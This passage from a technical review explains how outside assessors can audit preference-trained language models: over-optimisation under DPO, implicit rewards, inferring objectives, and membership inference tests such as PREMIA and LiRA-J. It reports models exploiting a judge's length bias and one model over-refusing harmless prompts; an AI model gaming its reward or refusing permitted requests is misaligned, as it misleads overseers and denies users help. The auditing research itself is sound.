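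Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern in direct methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the similar method SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose as the models moved away from the reference model, then fell. At the values of β that limited this movement least, models often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest (6.9 billion) showed little or no decline under IPO.

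A formula from the work on reward models fitted these results well:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so an assessor with several checkpoints could estimate whether the released model is past the peak. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the peak is only an estimate. The DPO loss could not replace this test because it had almost no relationship with the win rate.

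He, Guo and colleagues (2026) confirm the pattern on HH-RLHF in *Ultra-DPO*. As DPO continued, the model got better at ranking held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. An RLHF run showed no such decline over the range they tested. When both models were still close to the reference, though, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The case against DPO therefore applies only to runs that move the model far from the reference.

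Results on HH-RLHF may depend on the details of a run. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, could not reproduce DPO's published results on that dataset. In their attempts, DPO did not beat ordinary fine-tuning, and results varied widely from run to run.

### Fresh responses from the current model

Online DPO, which trains on responses from the current model, can reduce drift during training. In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues compared this approach with DPO on fixed pairs and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm then usual in RLHF. Their safety tests used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters:

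- DPO on a fixed safety dataset raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 55.4%.
- Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from that dataset before DPO raised the share to 71.8%. Some of this gain may come from imitating safe responses and not from better coverage.
- Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO on fresh responses reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.
- PPO reached 99.5%, and its responses were also rated much more helpful.

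DPO made a fine-tuned model worse at competitive programming problems, even when it used fresh responses. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems. It solved none after DPO on fixed pairs, 3.2% after DPO on fresh responses, and 22.4% after PPO. PPO needed careful tuning to get this result. On the easiest problems in another coding test, an untuned version of PPO cut the model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%.

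Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a much smaller difference between DPO and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics and on chat prompts, and compared DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each of several responses to a prompt against the group's average.

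| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, responses written before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The starting model wrote the fixed responses, so the weaker results of the fixed-data runs did not come from another model's style. They are good evidence that drift during training matters. Updating the response-writing model every ten steps worked almost as well as updating it every step. In the mathematics runs with fresh responses, the chosen responses did not become much less likely, and adding a fine-tuning term to the loss did not help.

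The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain why they disagree about DPO. They also differed in what they did when the model found no correct solution to a problem. In one coding test, Xu, Fu and colleagues took a correct solution from the dataset, which reintroduced responses the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems.

Fresh responses also have theoretical support. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that each round can move the model closer to the target, so its next responses cover the target better and their labels are more informative. To reach an error of ε, DPO with fresh responses needs about C · log(1/ε) labels, where C is a related measure of coverage. In the worst case, any method limited to the starting model's responses needs about C / ε².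 Leaving out constants, an error of 0.01 takes 4.6C labels with fresh responses and 10,000C without. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple class of models and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences.

Real judges have faults that a model can exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses grew longer in their chat runs because the reward model favoured length, so they corrected for length when picking the final checkpoint. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. Training on fresh responses does not remove the need to limit how far the model moves from the reference model. SimPO works well on fixed data without a reference model, but a related form of reinforcement learning often over-optimised when Çağatan and Akgün tried it on fresh responses. RLHF with the usual KL penalty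 remained stable.

#### Extra records to keep

In the version of online DPO described in *Humanline* (2025), the developers save a checkpoint after each round and use it as both the model and the reference for the next. They also discard about 18% of the pairs because the two responses' scores are too close. For a run like this, an assessor would need:

- every response, its score and the resulting pairs, including any the developer discarded
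- the prompts that the run skipped because all the responses were right or all were wrong
- the exact judge and the minimum difference in score
- the sampling settings, and the checkpoint that wrote each batch
- the steps at which the developer updated the writer and the reference model

Whether the reference model is updated during training affects performance as well as repeatability. When Lanchantin and colleagues left it unchanged in their mathematics runs, the trained model's responses were more likely to become very short, and its performance fell.

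The judge may also change during training. Ultra-DPO, a method from He and colleagues, scores fresh responses with the implicit reward of the model being trained, so an assessor can reconstruct those scores only from that run's checkpoints.

### New prompts and later training

Collecting new responses to the same prompts does not help with prompts the data leaves out. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model on chat prompts alone, its math score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though the model generated its own responses throughout training.

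Later training can also undo earlier gains. The model trained on mathematics scored 58.7%, but after further training on chat prompts it scored 33.3%, well below its starting score. An assessment made between the two stages would have missed this drop. Training on both kinds of prompt together largely avoided the drop, with a score of 57.3%.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then asked it to summarise news articles. An AI judge compared its summaries with human ones. After fine-tuning on Reddit alone, the model won 36.1% of the comparisons on news. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences raised this to only 38.3%. With KTO, the model won 51.1% on news, well below its 81.1% on Reddit.

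News was already harder for the pretrained model, which had a gap of 29 points, so that 30-point gap for KTO does not mean that preference training damaged the model's news summaries. An assessor who finds a gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts should therefore measure the same gap before preference training.

Including news in the fine-tuning stage raised the DPO model's score on news to 68.5%, although the preference pairs still came only from Reddit. A model can therefore get some of its coverage from an earlier stage. The best DPO result, 78.5%, came from synthetic pairs in which the chosen response was always a larger model's news summary. Training on these pairs also made the model's output much less varied, and a win rate does not measure variety.

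The size of the shift matters too. Moving from engineering questions to cooking questions changed the scores much less. In safety training, one DPO version of Olmo 3 scored 17 points lower on prompts about violence than on the cybercrime prompts its preference pairs covered.

### Checks for an assessor

An assessor can compare the preference data with the model's own samples. The assessor takes a few hundred prompts from the dataset, samples several responses to each from the models before and after preference training, and looks for common behaviour that the pairs never compare. If 15% of the trained model's answers to legal questions refuse to discuss the law, and no pair contains such a refusal, the labels are no evidence that annotators would approve of those refusals. This requires record access to the pairs and query access to both models. With weight access, the assessor can also calculate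 whether the dataset's responses are much less probable, per token, than the model's own.

An assessor should plot the log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses separately. If the developer logged them during training, access to those records is enough. Otherwise, the assessor needs the preference pairs and the weights of the reference model and several checkpoints. With the final weights but no earlier checkpoints, the assessor could tell that the chosen responses had become less likely, but not when. If the chosen responses have become less likely, the assessor should sample new responses to the same prompts and read what has replaced them. With the pairs and the starting weights, an assessor can also calculate CHES scores before training begins.

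To detect over-optimisation, the assessor has people compare responses from successive checkpoints with the reference model's. Query access is enough if the developer makes the checkpoints available, but calculating their KL divergence from the reference model requires the models' weights or the probabilities they assign to the sampled responses. An AI judge costs less than human raters, but it should not be the model that labelled the training data, because it could favour the same mistakes again.

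**Collecting new labels on prompts from actual use** is the most direct way to test a model on unfamiliar prompts. The assessor needs query access to the models before and after preference training, and record access to a sample of real prompts with personal details removed. Public collections such as WildChat, which contains a million conversations with ChatGPT, are a rough substitute when the developer won't share its own. The assessor should draw the sample at random, because a developer's selection might leave out the hardest cases. About 400 comparisons will give an overall win rate to within 5 percentage points. But a subject that makes up 2% of use would account for only about eight of them, so the assessor should sample rare, high-stakes subjects separately.

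## Recovering the learned preferences from the trained model

An assessor who holds the weights from before and after preference training can calculate how far training raised or lowered the probability of any response, even one that neither model would produce. For a model trained with DPO, this change gives the implicit reward.

### Computing the score

The assessor puts the prompt into the chat format used in training, adds the response, and runs the text through the trained model. Adding up the logarithms of the response's token probabilities gives its log-probability. The assessor then does the same with the reference model, subtracts its result from the trained model's, and multiplies by β. The resulting scores rank different responses to the same prompt. β changes the size of the gaps between scores but not their order, so an assessor who doesn't know β can still produce the ranking.

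The table shows the log-probabilities of two responses, A and B, and how the choice of reference affects the result.

| | Response A | Response B | Result at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −40 | −42 | |
| Correct reference model | −45 | −44 | A leads by 0.3 |
| Wrong reference model | −41 | −46 | B leads by 0.3 |

With the correct reference, training raised A's log-probability by 5 and B's by 2, so A's implicit reward is higher by 0.1 × 3. With the wrong reference, such as an earlier fine-tuning checkpoint, A's log-probability seems to have risen by 1 and B's by 4. The trained weights are the same and the arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the inferred preference is reversed.

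A developer that wants outsiders to check its model has to keep the exact reference checkpoint, because assessors need it as evidence. If later training has overwritten part of the DPO stage's effect, they also need the checkpoint from the end of that stage.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a test of whether scoring models notice subtle errors, measured how accuracy changes when there is no reference model at all. It scored responses with four DPO models, first using each model's reference and then using only the trained model's log-probability. Without the reference, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.4% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, and from 58.8% to 44.6%, which is worse than guessing, for one trained on the Nectar dataset.

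#### Scores for different prompts

Suppose an answer about a rent deposit has an implicit reward of 0.5 and an answer about cooking has 0.2. Each answer's full score also includes a prompt term, which drops out of the DPO loss. If the prompt terms are 0.1 and 0.9, the full scores are 0.6 and 1.1, but if they are 0.9 and 0.1, the full scores are 1.4 and 0.3. We can't tell from the preference data which values are right, because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs has the same problem, although its scores appear to be on one scale.

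The prompt term cancels in the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so an assessor can compare gaps across prompts. Gaps tend to be larger for long responses because the log-ratio adds up over more tokens.

#### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO and ORPO use no reference model, but each loss contains a score that an assessor can compute from the final weights. The score is β times the average log-probability per token for SimPO, and the log-odds of the geometric mean of the token probabilities for ORPO.

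Suppose A has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and B has 60 with an average of −0.7. B scores higher by 0.2 under SimPO with a β of 2, and by about 0.19 under ORPO. Yet the model is about seven times as likely to write A as B, because A's total log-probability is higher by 2. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that nobody knows how to sample text according to length-corrected probabilities, so a ranking based on them may be a poor guide to what a model writes.

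These scores also reflect what the model learned before preference training, so the assessor has to subtract the starting checkpoint's scores to isolate the effect of that training.

### How far to trust the ranking

An implicit reward is useful as evidence only if it correctly ranks responses that were not in the training data. The natural comparison is a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

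Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both implicit and separate reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two kinds were nearly even, with the separate reward model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

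The difference also affected later training. When Lin and colleagues used each score to label fresh responses for two more rounds of DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that the implicit reward was less accurate than a separately trained reward model, even on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. This was true at all three model sizes, across four random seeds. The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and gave both methods the data in the same order.

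#### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness to how each score depends on individual tokens. A separate reward model turns a finished response into a list of numbers (its internal representation) and computes the score from them. Two wordings of the same advice tend to have similar representations, so training that raises one's score usually raises the other's.

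The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. "Ask" and "Request" might both be good first words for advice to the tenant, but the probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to one. Raising the probability of "Ask" can therefore lower that of "Request", and with it the implicit reward of an equally good response.

To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both the separate reward models and the implicit reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward had reversed the preference for almost every new wording.

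Training on eight stock responses is an extreme case. The researchers also trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the much more varied UltraFeedback data and separately on mathematics. The table shows some of their results, along with others in which both kinds of score came from the same training data.

| Source | Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
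| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Razin and colleagues | Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Lin and colleagues (Mistral 7B) | HH-RLHF | Five other preference datasets | 68.1% | 63.2% |
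| *RM-Bench* | HH-RLHF | Subtle errors in four subjects | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| *RM-Bench* | Nectar | Subtle errors in four subjects | 54.1% | 58.8% |

The implicit reward did better in RM-Bench for all four training datasets. RM-Bench suggests that the reference model is responsible. Another possible reason is the choice of subjects. More than half of the test prompts concern mathematics or code, and Razin and colleagues also found an advantage for the implicit reward on those subjects after training on chat data. But in a similar test of reasoning by Lin and colleagues, the implicit reward did better after training on votes from Chatbot Arena and worse after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback.

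An assessor should word each response in several ways and check that the ranking stays the same. Measuring the score's accuracy on pairs where the better response is beyond dispute also helps, provided the pairs cover the same subject as the question under investigation.

#### Uses that rely on the score

Some researchers trust the implicit reward enough to select training data with it. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used an existing DPO model and its reference model to score every pair in four datasets, and kept the tenth with the smallest reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. When they trained a different model on these pairs with DPO, it beat a model trained on the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons.

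The result shows that the gaps are useful beyond the model they came from, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking is right. The researchers counted negative gaps as smaller than zero, so the selected tenth would include the pairs on which the implicit reward most strongly contradicted the label. If the score were reliable, many of those labels would be wrong, and training on them should have done harm.

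*RewardBench* (2024), a collection of test pairs, proposes a use closer to an assessor's, which is to check a DPO model's safety preferences by looking at which responses its implicit reward scores higher. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked refusals first for 80.5% of the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, but ranked helpful answers first for only 41.6% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This suggests that the model refuses too much. For the largest Tülu 2 model, the figures were 85.7% and 90.4%.

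The scores can also reveal a change in the preference data. Two versions of the Zephyr model differed only in how the developers had filtered UltraFeedback. One scored 74.3% on safety and the other 61.0%. *RewardBench* attributes the gap to the removal of refusals from the data. An assessor with only the weights could have noticed the gap but not determined its cause.

### Ranking a response higher without writing it

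The implicit reward measures only how the model's log-probabilities have changed from the reference model's, so it can be higher for a response that the model is unlikely to write. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one, and DPO has reduced this difference to 4. With a β of 0.1, the implicit reward is now 0.6 higher for the chosen response, but the model is still about 55 times as likely to write the rejected one. Training would have to reduce the loss on the pair from its initial 0.693 to below 0.313 to make the chosen response more likely.

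Models trained with DPO often still rank the rejected response above the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF. When its held-out loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. On another dataset, a published DPO version of Zephyr gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs, or 54% after a correction for length.

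The gap can be even wider for difficult tasks. Razin and colleagues trained a model on the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, but the model did not produce a single valid route.

Their theory explains how this is possible. With a β of 0.1, training can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin of 1 just by making right answers about 22,000 times as likely. If the reference model produced a right answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model would still produce one only about once in 45,000.

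When a developer claims that its model values honesty, a high implicit reward for honest answers is evidence that training pushed the model towards honesty, but the model may still write dishonest answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes that a model's ranking of the stored pairs can improve while its own responses get worse. An assessor should report the implicit reward and the raw probabilities separately, and also sample the model's responses.

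### What a separate reward model offers

A separate reward model needs no reference checkpoint, and its scores depend less on exact wording than implicit rewards do. It also tends to rank responses more accurately. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well scores generalise across different preferences, the best reward model ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55.4% correctly. The two models had different training data, so the type of score may account for only part of that difference.

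An assessor can also look for the answers a reward model scores highest and lowest, as Christian did by scoring every possible one-token answer and reading the top and bottom of the ranking.

The same search takes less computation with an implicit reward. A reward model has to score each answer separately, but one run of a language model gives the probability of every possible next token, so one run each of the trained and reference models produces the whole list. However, the list ranks tokens by the proportional change in their probability, so a junk token that rises from one in a trillion to one in ten billion has a log-ratio of 4.6, while a sensible answer that rises from 10% to 60% has a log-ratio of 1.8. An assessor could leave out every token that has a very low probability under both models, instead of reweighting the scores as Christian and colleagues did.

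Nobody can list all possible longer responses, but the assessor can sample a few thousand from both models, add some written by people or other models, sort them by score within each prompt, and read the top and bottom. The result depends on which responses are in the pool and how well the score picks out the best of several. *RMGAP* also tested how well scores do this, and the same reward model succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the implicit reward.

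The implicit reward has an advantage over even a more accurate reward model because it comes from the weights of the model under examination. A reward model shows what the developer's reinforcement learning aimed at, but the language model may have learned something else.

### Testing whether the scores are stable

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether scores remain reliable when users make typing errors or when a response arrives in a different format, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. The test works for both separate reward models and DPO models.

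For each preference pair, the test computes the scoring model's confidence in the better response, σ(score of the better response − score of the worse one). It then changes the prompt or the responses in a way that should not affect which response is preferred, and computes the confidence again. Five of the changes are to the prompt, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five are to the responses, and include using synonyms, adding length, changing the formatting and translating the text.

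The effect size of a weakness is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. If confidence falls by 0.06 on average with a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size is 0.3. To check whether chance could explain it, the test flips the sign of each pair's change at random, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. If random flipping rarely produces a result as large as the observed one, the weakness is probably not due to chance.

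Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm about a perfectly stable model. Zang and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses they report.

The test covered 26 models. On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of them, so separate reward models are sensitive to surface form too. The two DPO models were near opposite extremes. Tülu 2 13B had no significant weakness on chat, while SOLAR 10.7B was significantly weak to all five changes to the responses and had the largest effect in the chat comparison (0.906, for added formatting). An assessor therefore can't assume that one DPO model's scores are stable because another's are.

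A score can pass the test and still be wrong, because a model that confidently prefers the wrong response in both versions of a pair would show no fall in confidence. For DPO models, the confidence also depends on β, so an assessor should use the value from training and report it.

### Inferring an objective from responses

Reward Auditor needs a score to test. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer one from what a model writes before and after training, and estimate how uncertain the score is.

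Their method represents each response as a list of features, φ, taken from a language model's internal states. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ. For each prompt, it treats the trained model's response as the winner over the original model's response, and applies the Bradley–Terry model:

p(trained model's response wins) = σ( α · θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) )

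Here φ⁺ belongs to the trained model's response, φ⁻ to the original's, and α is a fixed scale. Many values of θ may fit equally well. If the trained model's responses are always both shorter and more polite, the objective could have been politeness, brevity or a mixture. The method therefore calculates a probability distribution over θ instead of a single best answer. The distribution stays wide when the responses fit two explanations equally well, and narrows when responses to new prompts fit one better than the other.

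Bou and colleagues tested this on six models with up to about 1 billion parameters, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. They added the evidence in five rounds, then used the inferred reward to train a fresh copy of the original model. The copy trained with the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, off-topic text. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true objective, and the text stayed fluent.

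Retraining is a demanding check, because a reward that only describes the old responses can fail once a model starts to exploit it. The uncertainty estimates call for more caution, because the distribution over θ usually narrows as data accumulates, even if no weighted sum of these features could express the real objective. Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty rose with a response's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989), but a weighted sum would produce much of that correlation automatically, since larger feature values multiply the uncertainty in the weights.

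The experiments used one known objective and responses of about 20 tokens, and they didn't include DPO models. The method also treats every change in the model's responses as an intended result of training, but in DPO, likelihood displacement can make a model write responses that no annotator preferred. An assessor would have to compare the inferred objective with the preference pairs to tell an intended change from a side effect.

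In its favour, the method needs only the two models' responses if the assessor takes the features from a public model. It could therefore work with query access, as long as the developer lets the assessor query the earlier checkpoint.

### Traces in weights and activations

An assessor with the weights from before and after training can also subtract one set from the other. The result shows how much training changed the weights and in which parts of the model, but it doesn't directly show which responses the training favoured.

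The size of the weight change is still useful as a warning. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tracked Pythia 2.8B through DPO training and found that over-optimisation was associated with the distance between each checkpoint's weights and the starting weights. When the weights were far from where they started, the rankings kept improving while the win rate fell. Good rankings are therefore poor evidence of good responses in a model whose weights have changed a lot. But the distance at which this happens in one small model can't serve as a threshold for others.

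Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, are more promising evidence of what the learned preferences were. An assessor can run the same responses through the model before and after DPO and look for internal features that have become more or less active. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiment, features that distinguished chosen from rejected responses predicted most of the change in the model's writing, which gives some reason to expect a readable trace. But they used known preference data to predict how the model would change. An assessor without the data has to infer the preferences from the changes, and several different datasets could strengthen the same feature. Changes in activations are therefore best used to choose which responses to score and which prompts to test.

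## Testing whether particular data was used in training

The weights from before and after preference training can also help an assessor check whether a developer trained on a particular preference pair. This matters when a developer names the datasets it used, and even more when it denies using some, such as its customers' conversations. In a membership test, the assessor looks for signs that the model fits a pair better than it would have without training on it. Most of these tests come from privacy research, where researchers call them membership inference attacks. The assessor can only test a pair they already have and suspect was used.

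### The PREMIA test

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership test for preference data called PREMIA. For each response, it computes a probability ratio:

ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

This is the log-ratio, the same number that serves as a score of preference, without the logarithm. DPO tends to raise the ratio for chosen responses and lower it for rejected ones. PREMIA therefore treats a high ratio as a sign of use if the response was chosen, and a low ratio as a sign of use if it was rejected. For a whole pair, it subtracts one ratio from the other:

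Δρ = ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)

If Δρ is above a threshold, the test classifies the pair as used in training. An assessor needs the weights of both models, or query access that returns the probability of any response the assessor supplies.

In the landlord example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give ratios of 7.39 and 0.05, so Δρ is 7.34. If training had not affected the pair, both ratios would be 1 and Δρ would be 0. With a threshold of 3, the test would correctly classify the landlord pair as used in training. But likelihood displacement could hide the same pair. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 give the same DPO loss, but the ratios are 0.05 and 0.0003, so Δρ is only 0.05. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) avoids this weakness by using a version of the test that subtracts average log-ratios per token.

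### Why DPO may leave a stronger trace than PPO

In RLHF with PPO, the stored preference pairs affect the language model only through the reward model, whereas DPO trains the language model on them directly. Feng, Kasa and colleagues argue that less information about any single pair should therefore reach the final model with PPO.

Their theoretical argument compares how far each method can fall short of the best achievable reward. On the stored pairs, the upper limit on DPO's shortfall includes only the error in the estimated reward, while PPO's limit includes a further estimation error. On new data, DPO's limit includes the extra error. DPO should therefore fit its training pairs more closely and generalise less well, and a closer fit is easier to detect.

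The argument leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also assumes that each method finds its best solution, and that the loss threshold separating used from unused examples is the same for every example. A smaller upper limit on the error doesn't prove that the error is smaller. A more general result in the same paper drops the assumption of a common threshold but assumes that losses on different examples are independent and follow the same distribution. It implies that the trace gets weaker as the dataset grows.

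The experiments support the conclusion more strongly than the theory does. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral 7B on two datasets. In the Stack Exchange data, the chosen answer is the one with more votes. In the IMDB data, the chosen film review is the one with the more positive tone.

| Data | What the test examined | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Chosen response | 0.80 | 0.52 |
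| Stack Exchange | Rejected response | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange | Whole pair | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| IMDB | Chosen response | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | Rejected response | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IMDB | Whole pair | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, a pair used in training scored higher than an unused one 93% of the time after DPO, but barely more than half the time after PPO. On IMDB, the test hardly worked for either method. Mistral learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data. After learning this general rule, it treated unused pairs much like used ones. The smallest GPT-2 model was easier to test on IMDB, with an AUROC of 0.77 for whole pairs.

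#### A substitute reference model

An assessor may not have the exact reference model. Feng, Kasa and colleagues tested two OpenLLaMA models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using each as the reference for the other. On Stack Exchange, the AUROC for whole pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.91 to 0.88 for the larger. A wrong reference can reverse the inferred preference between two responses, but here it lowered the membership test's AUROC by no more than 0.07. Both models belong to the same family, though, and results could be worse with an unrelated reference.

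#### How typical the training was

Feng, Kasa and colleagues trained all these models with LoRA, so the results may not apply to full fine-tuning. Their DPO runs made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, follow the original DPO paper's settings, making one pass at 5 × 10⁻⁷. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, but a thousandfold difference suggests unusually aggressive training. Feng, Kasa and colleagues also used a rate about nine times as high for DPO as for PPO, so the choice of method may not explain the whole gap between the DPO and PPO results.

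Later tests found weaker but detectable evidence of the training data. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) applied PREMIA's approach to three newer models trained with DPO on about 14,000 pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset. The AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen3 4B, 0.70 for Llama 3 8B and 0.65 for Gemma 2 2B.

Yang and colleagues reached an average of 0.80 with a Gemma 2 2B model after 100 steps of DPO with LoRA, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The test in each run included 83 to 100 pairs that had been used in training, and the model probably saw most of them just once. A training set this small makes detection easier, and the average comes from only three runs.

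Their study also shows how the mix of test pairs can distort an average. They added synthetic pairs that rewarded the model for withholding made-up private identifiers, and the overall AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. With the largest number of these privacy pairs, the AUROC was still 0.81 for both the original helpfulness pairs and the original harmlessness pairs, but 0.49 for the privacy pairs. The overall drop therefore didn't mean that the original pairs had become harder to detect. An assessor should report results separately for each source of data.

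#### Traces in reward models and other reinforcement learning

Work on code completion supports the contrast between direct training and RLHF. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found a very low risk that the final RLHF model would memorise data used only to train the reward model, but judged direct preference learning with IPO to be riskier. They measured whether a model could reproduce its training data, which is a stricter standard than a membership test.

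With RLHF, an assessor may need to look in the reward model for evidence that particular data was used. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares how likely a reward model is to rank a preference pair correctly when the pair was in its training data and when it was not. Including the pair usually made a correct ranking more likely. An assessor who can query only the chat model would miss this evidence.

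Some kinds of reinforcement learning are easier to test than PPO. *GRPO Privacy Is at Risk* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a membership test for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Comparing a pair with retrained models

Some pairs have a high score even if the model never trained on them, because the better response is obvious. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) adjusts for this. The assessor trains many "shadow models" on similar data, including the candidate pair in the training data for about half of them, and records the score each model gives the pair. The assessor then calculates whether the score from the developer's model is more typical of the shadow models that trained on the pair or of those that didn't.

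Suppose the gap between log-ratios for the landlord pair averages 5 in shadow models trained on that pair and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. If the gaps are normally distributed, a gap of 5 in the developer's model is about three times as likely if the developer trained on the pair as if it didn't. For an easier pair, the average might be 5 in both groups, and a gap of 5 would then be no evidence either way.

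*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at ICLR 2026, adapts LiRA to preference data as LiRA-J. The paper compares common post-training methods across several datasets and model families, and examines how regularisation affects the risk of membership inference. It recommends auditing aligned models with tests that account for preferences. LiRA-J requires much more of an assessor than PREMIA does, because the shadow models must be trained on similar data, using a process close to the developer's.

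#### Results under realistic conditions

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstated LiRA's reliability. They tested it on classifiers of images and shopping records, with 256 shadow models for each set-up. On one image dataset, LiRA detected 10.3% of the images used in training while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the unused ones. Detection fell to 2.7% with ordinary measures against overfitting, and to 0.5% when the classifier also started from a pretrained model. These changes did not make the classifiers less accurate.

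An outside assessor also has to set the threshold without knowing which examples the developer used. Jebreel and colleagues set it from the shadow models and aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% for the image models with measures against overfitting.

The verdicts were hard to reproduce too. Across 12 runs of the test with the same settings but different random seeds, 4,833 images were flagged at least once, and only 367 of them (7.6%) were flagged every time. The ranking of all the images by vulnerability was steadier, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between two runs. A ranking from repeated tests is therefore better evidence than a list of supposedly used examples from one test.

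These classifiers are very different from chat models, and the study did not test DPO. But *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found similar instability in pretrained language models with up to a billion parameters. LiRA's AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and many verdicts on individual examples were no more reliable than a coin toss. Preference datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so they should leave stronger traces, but individual verdicts could still be unstable.

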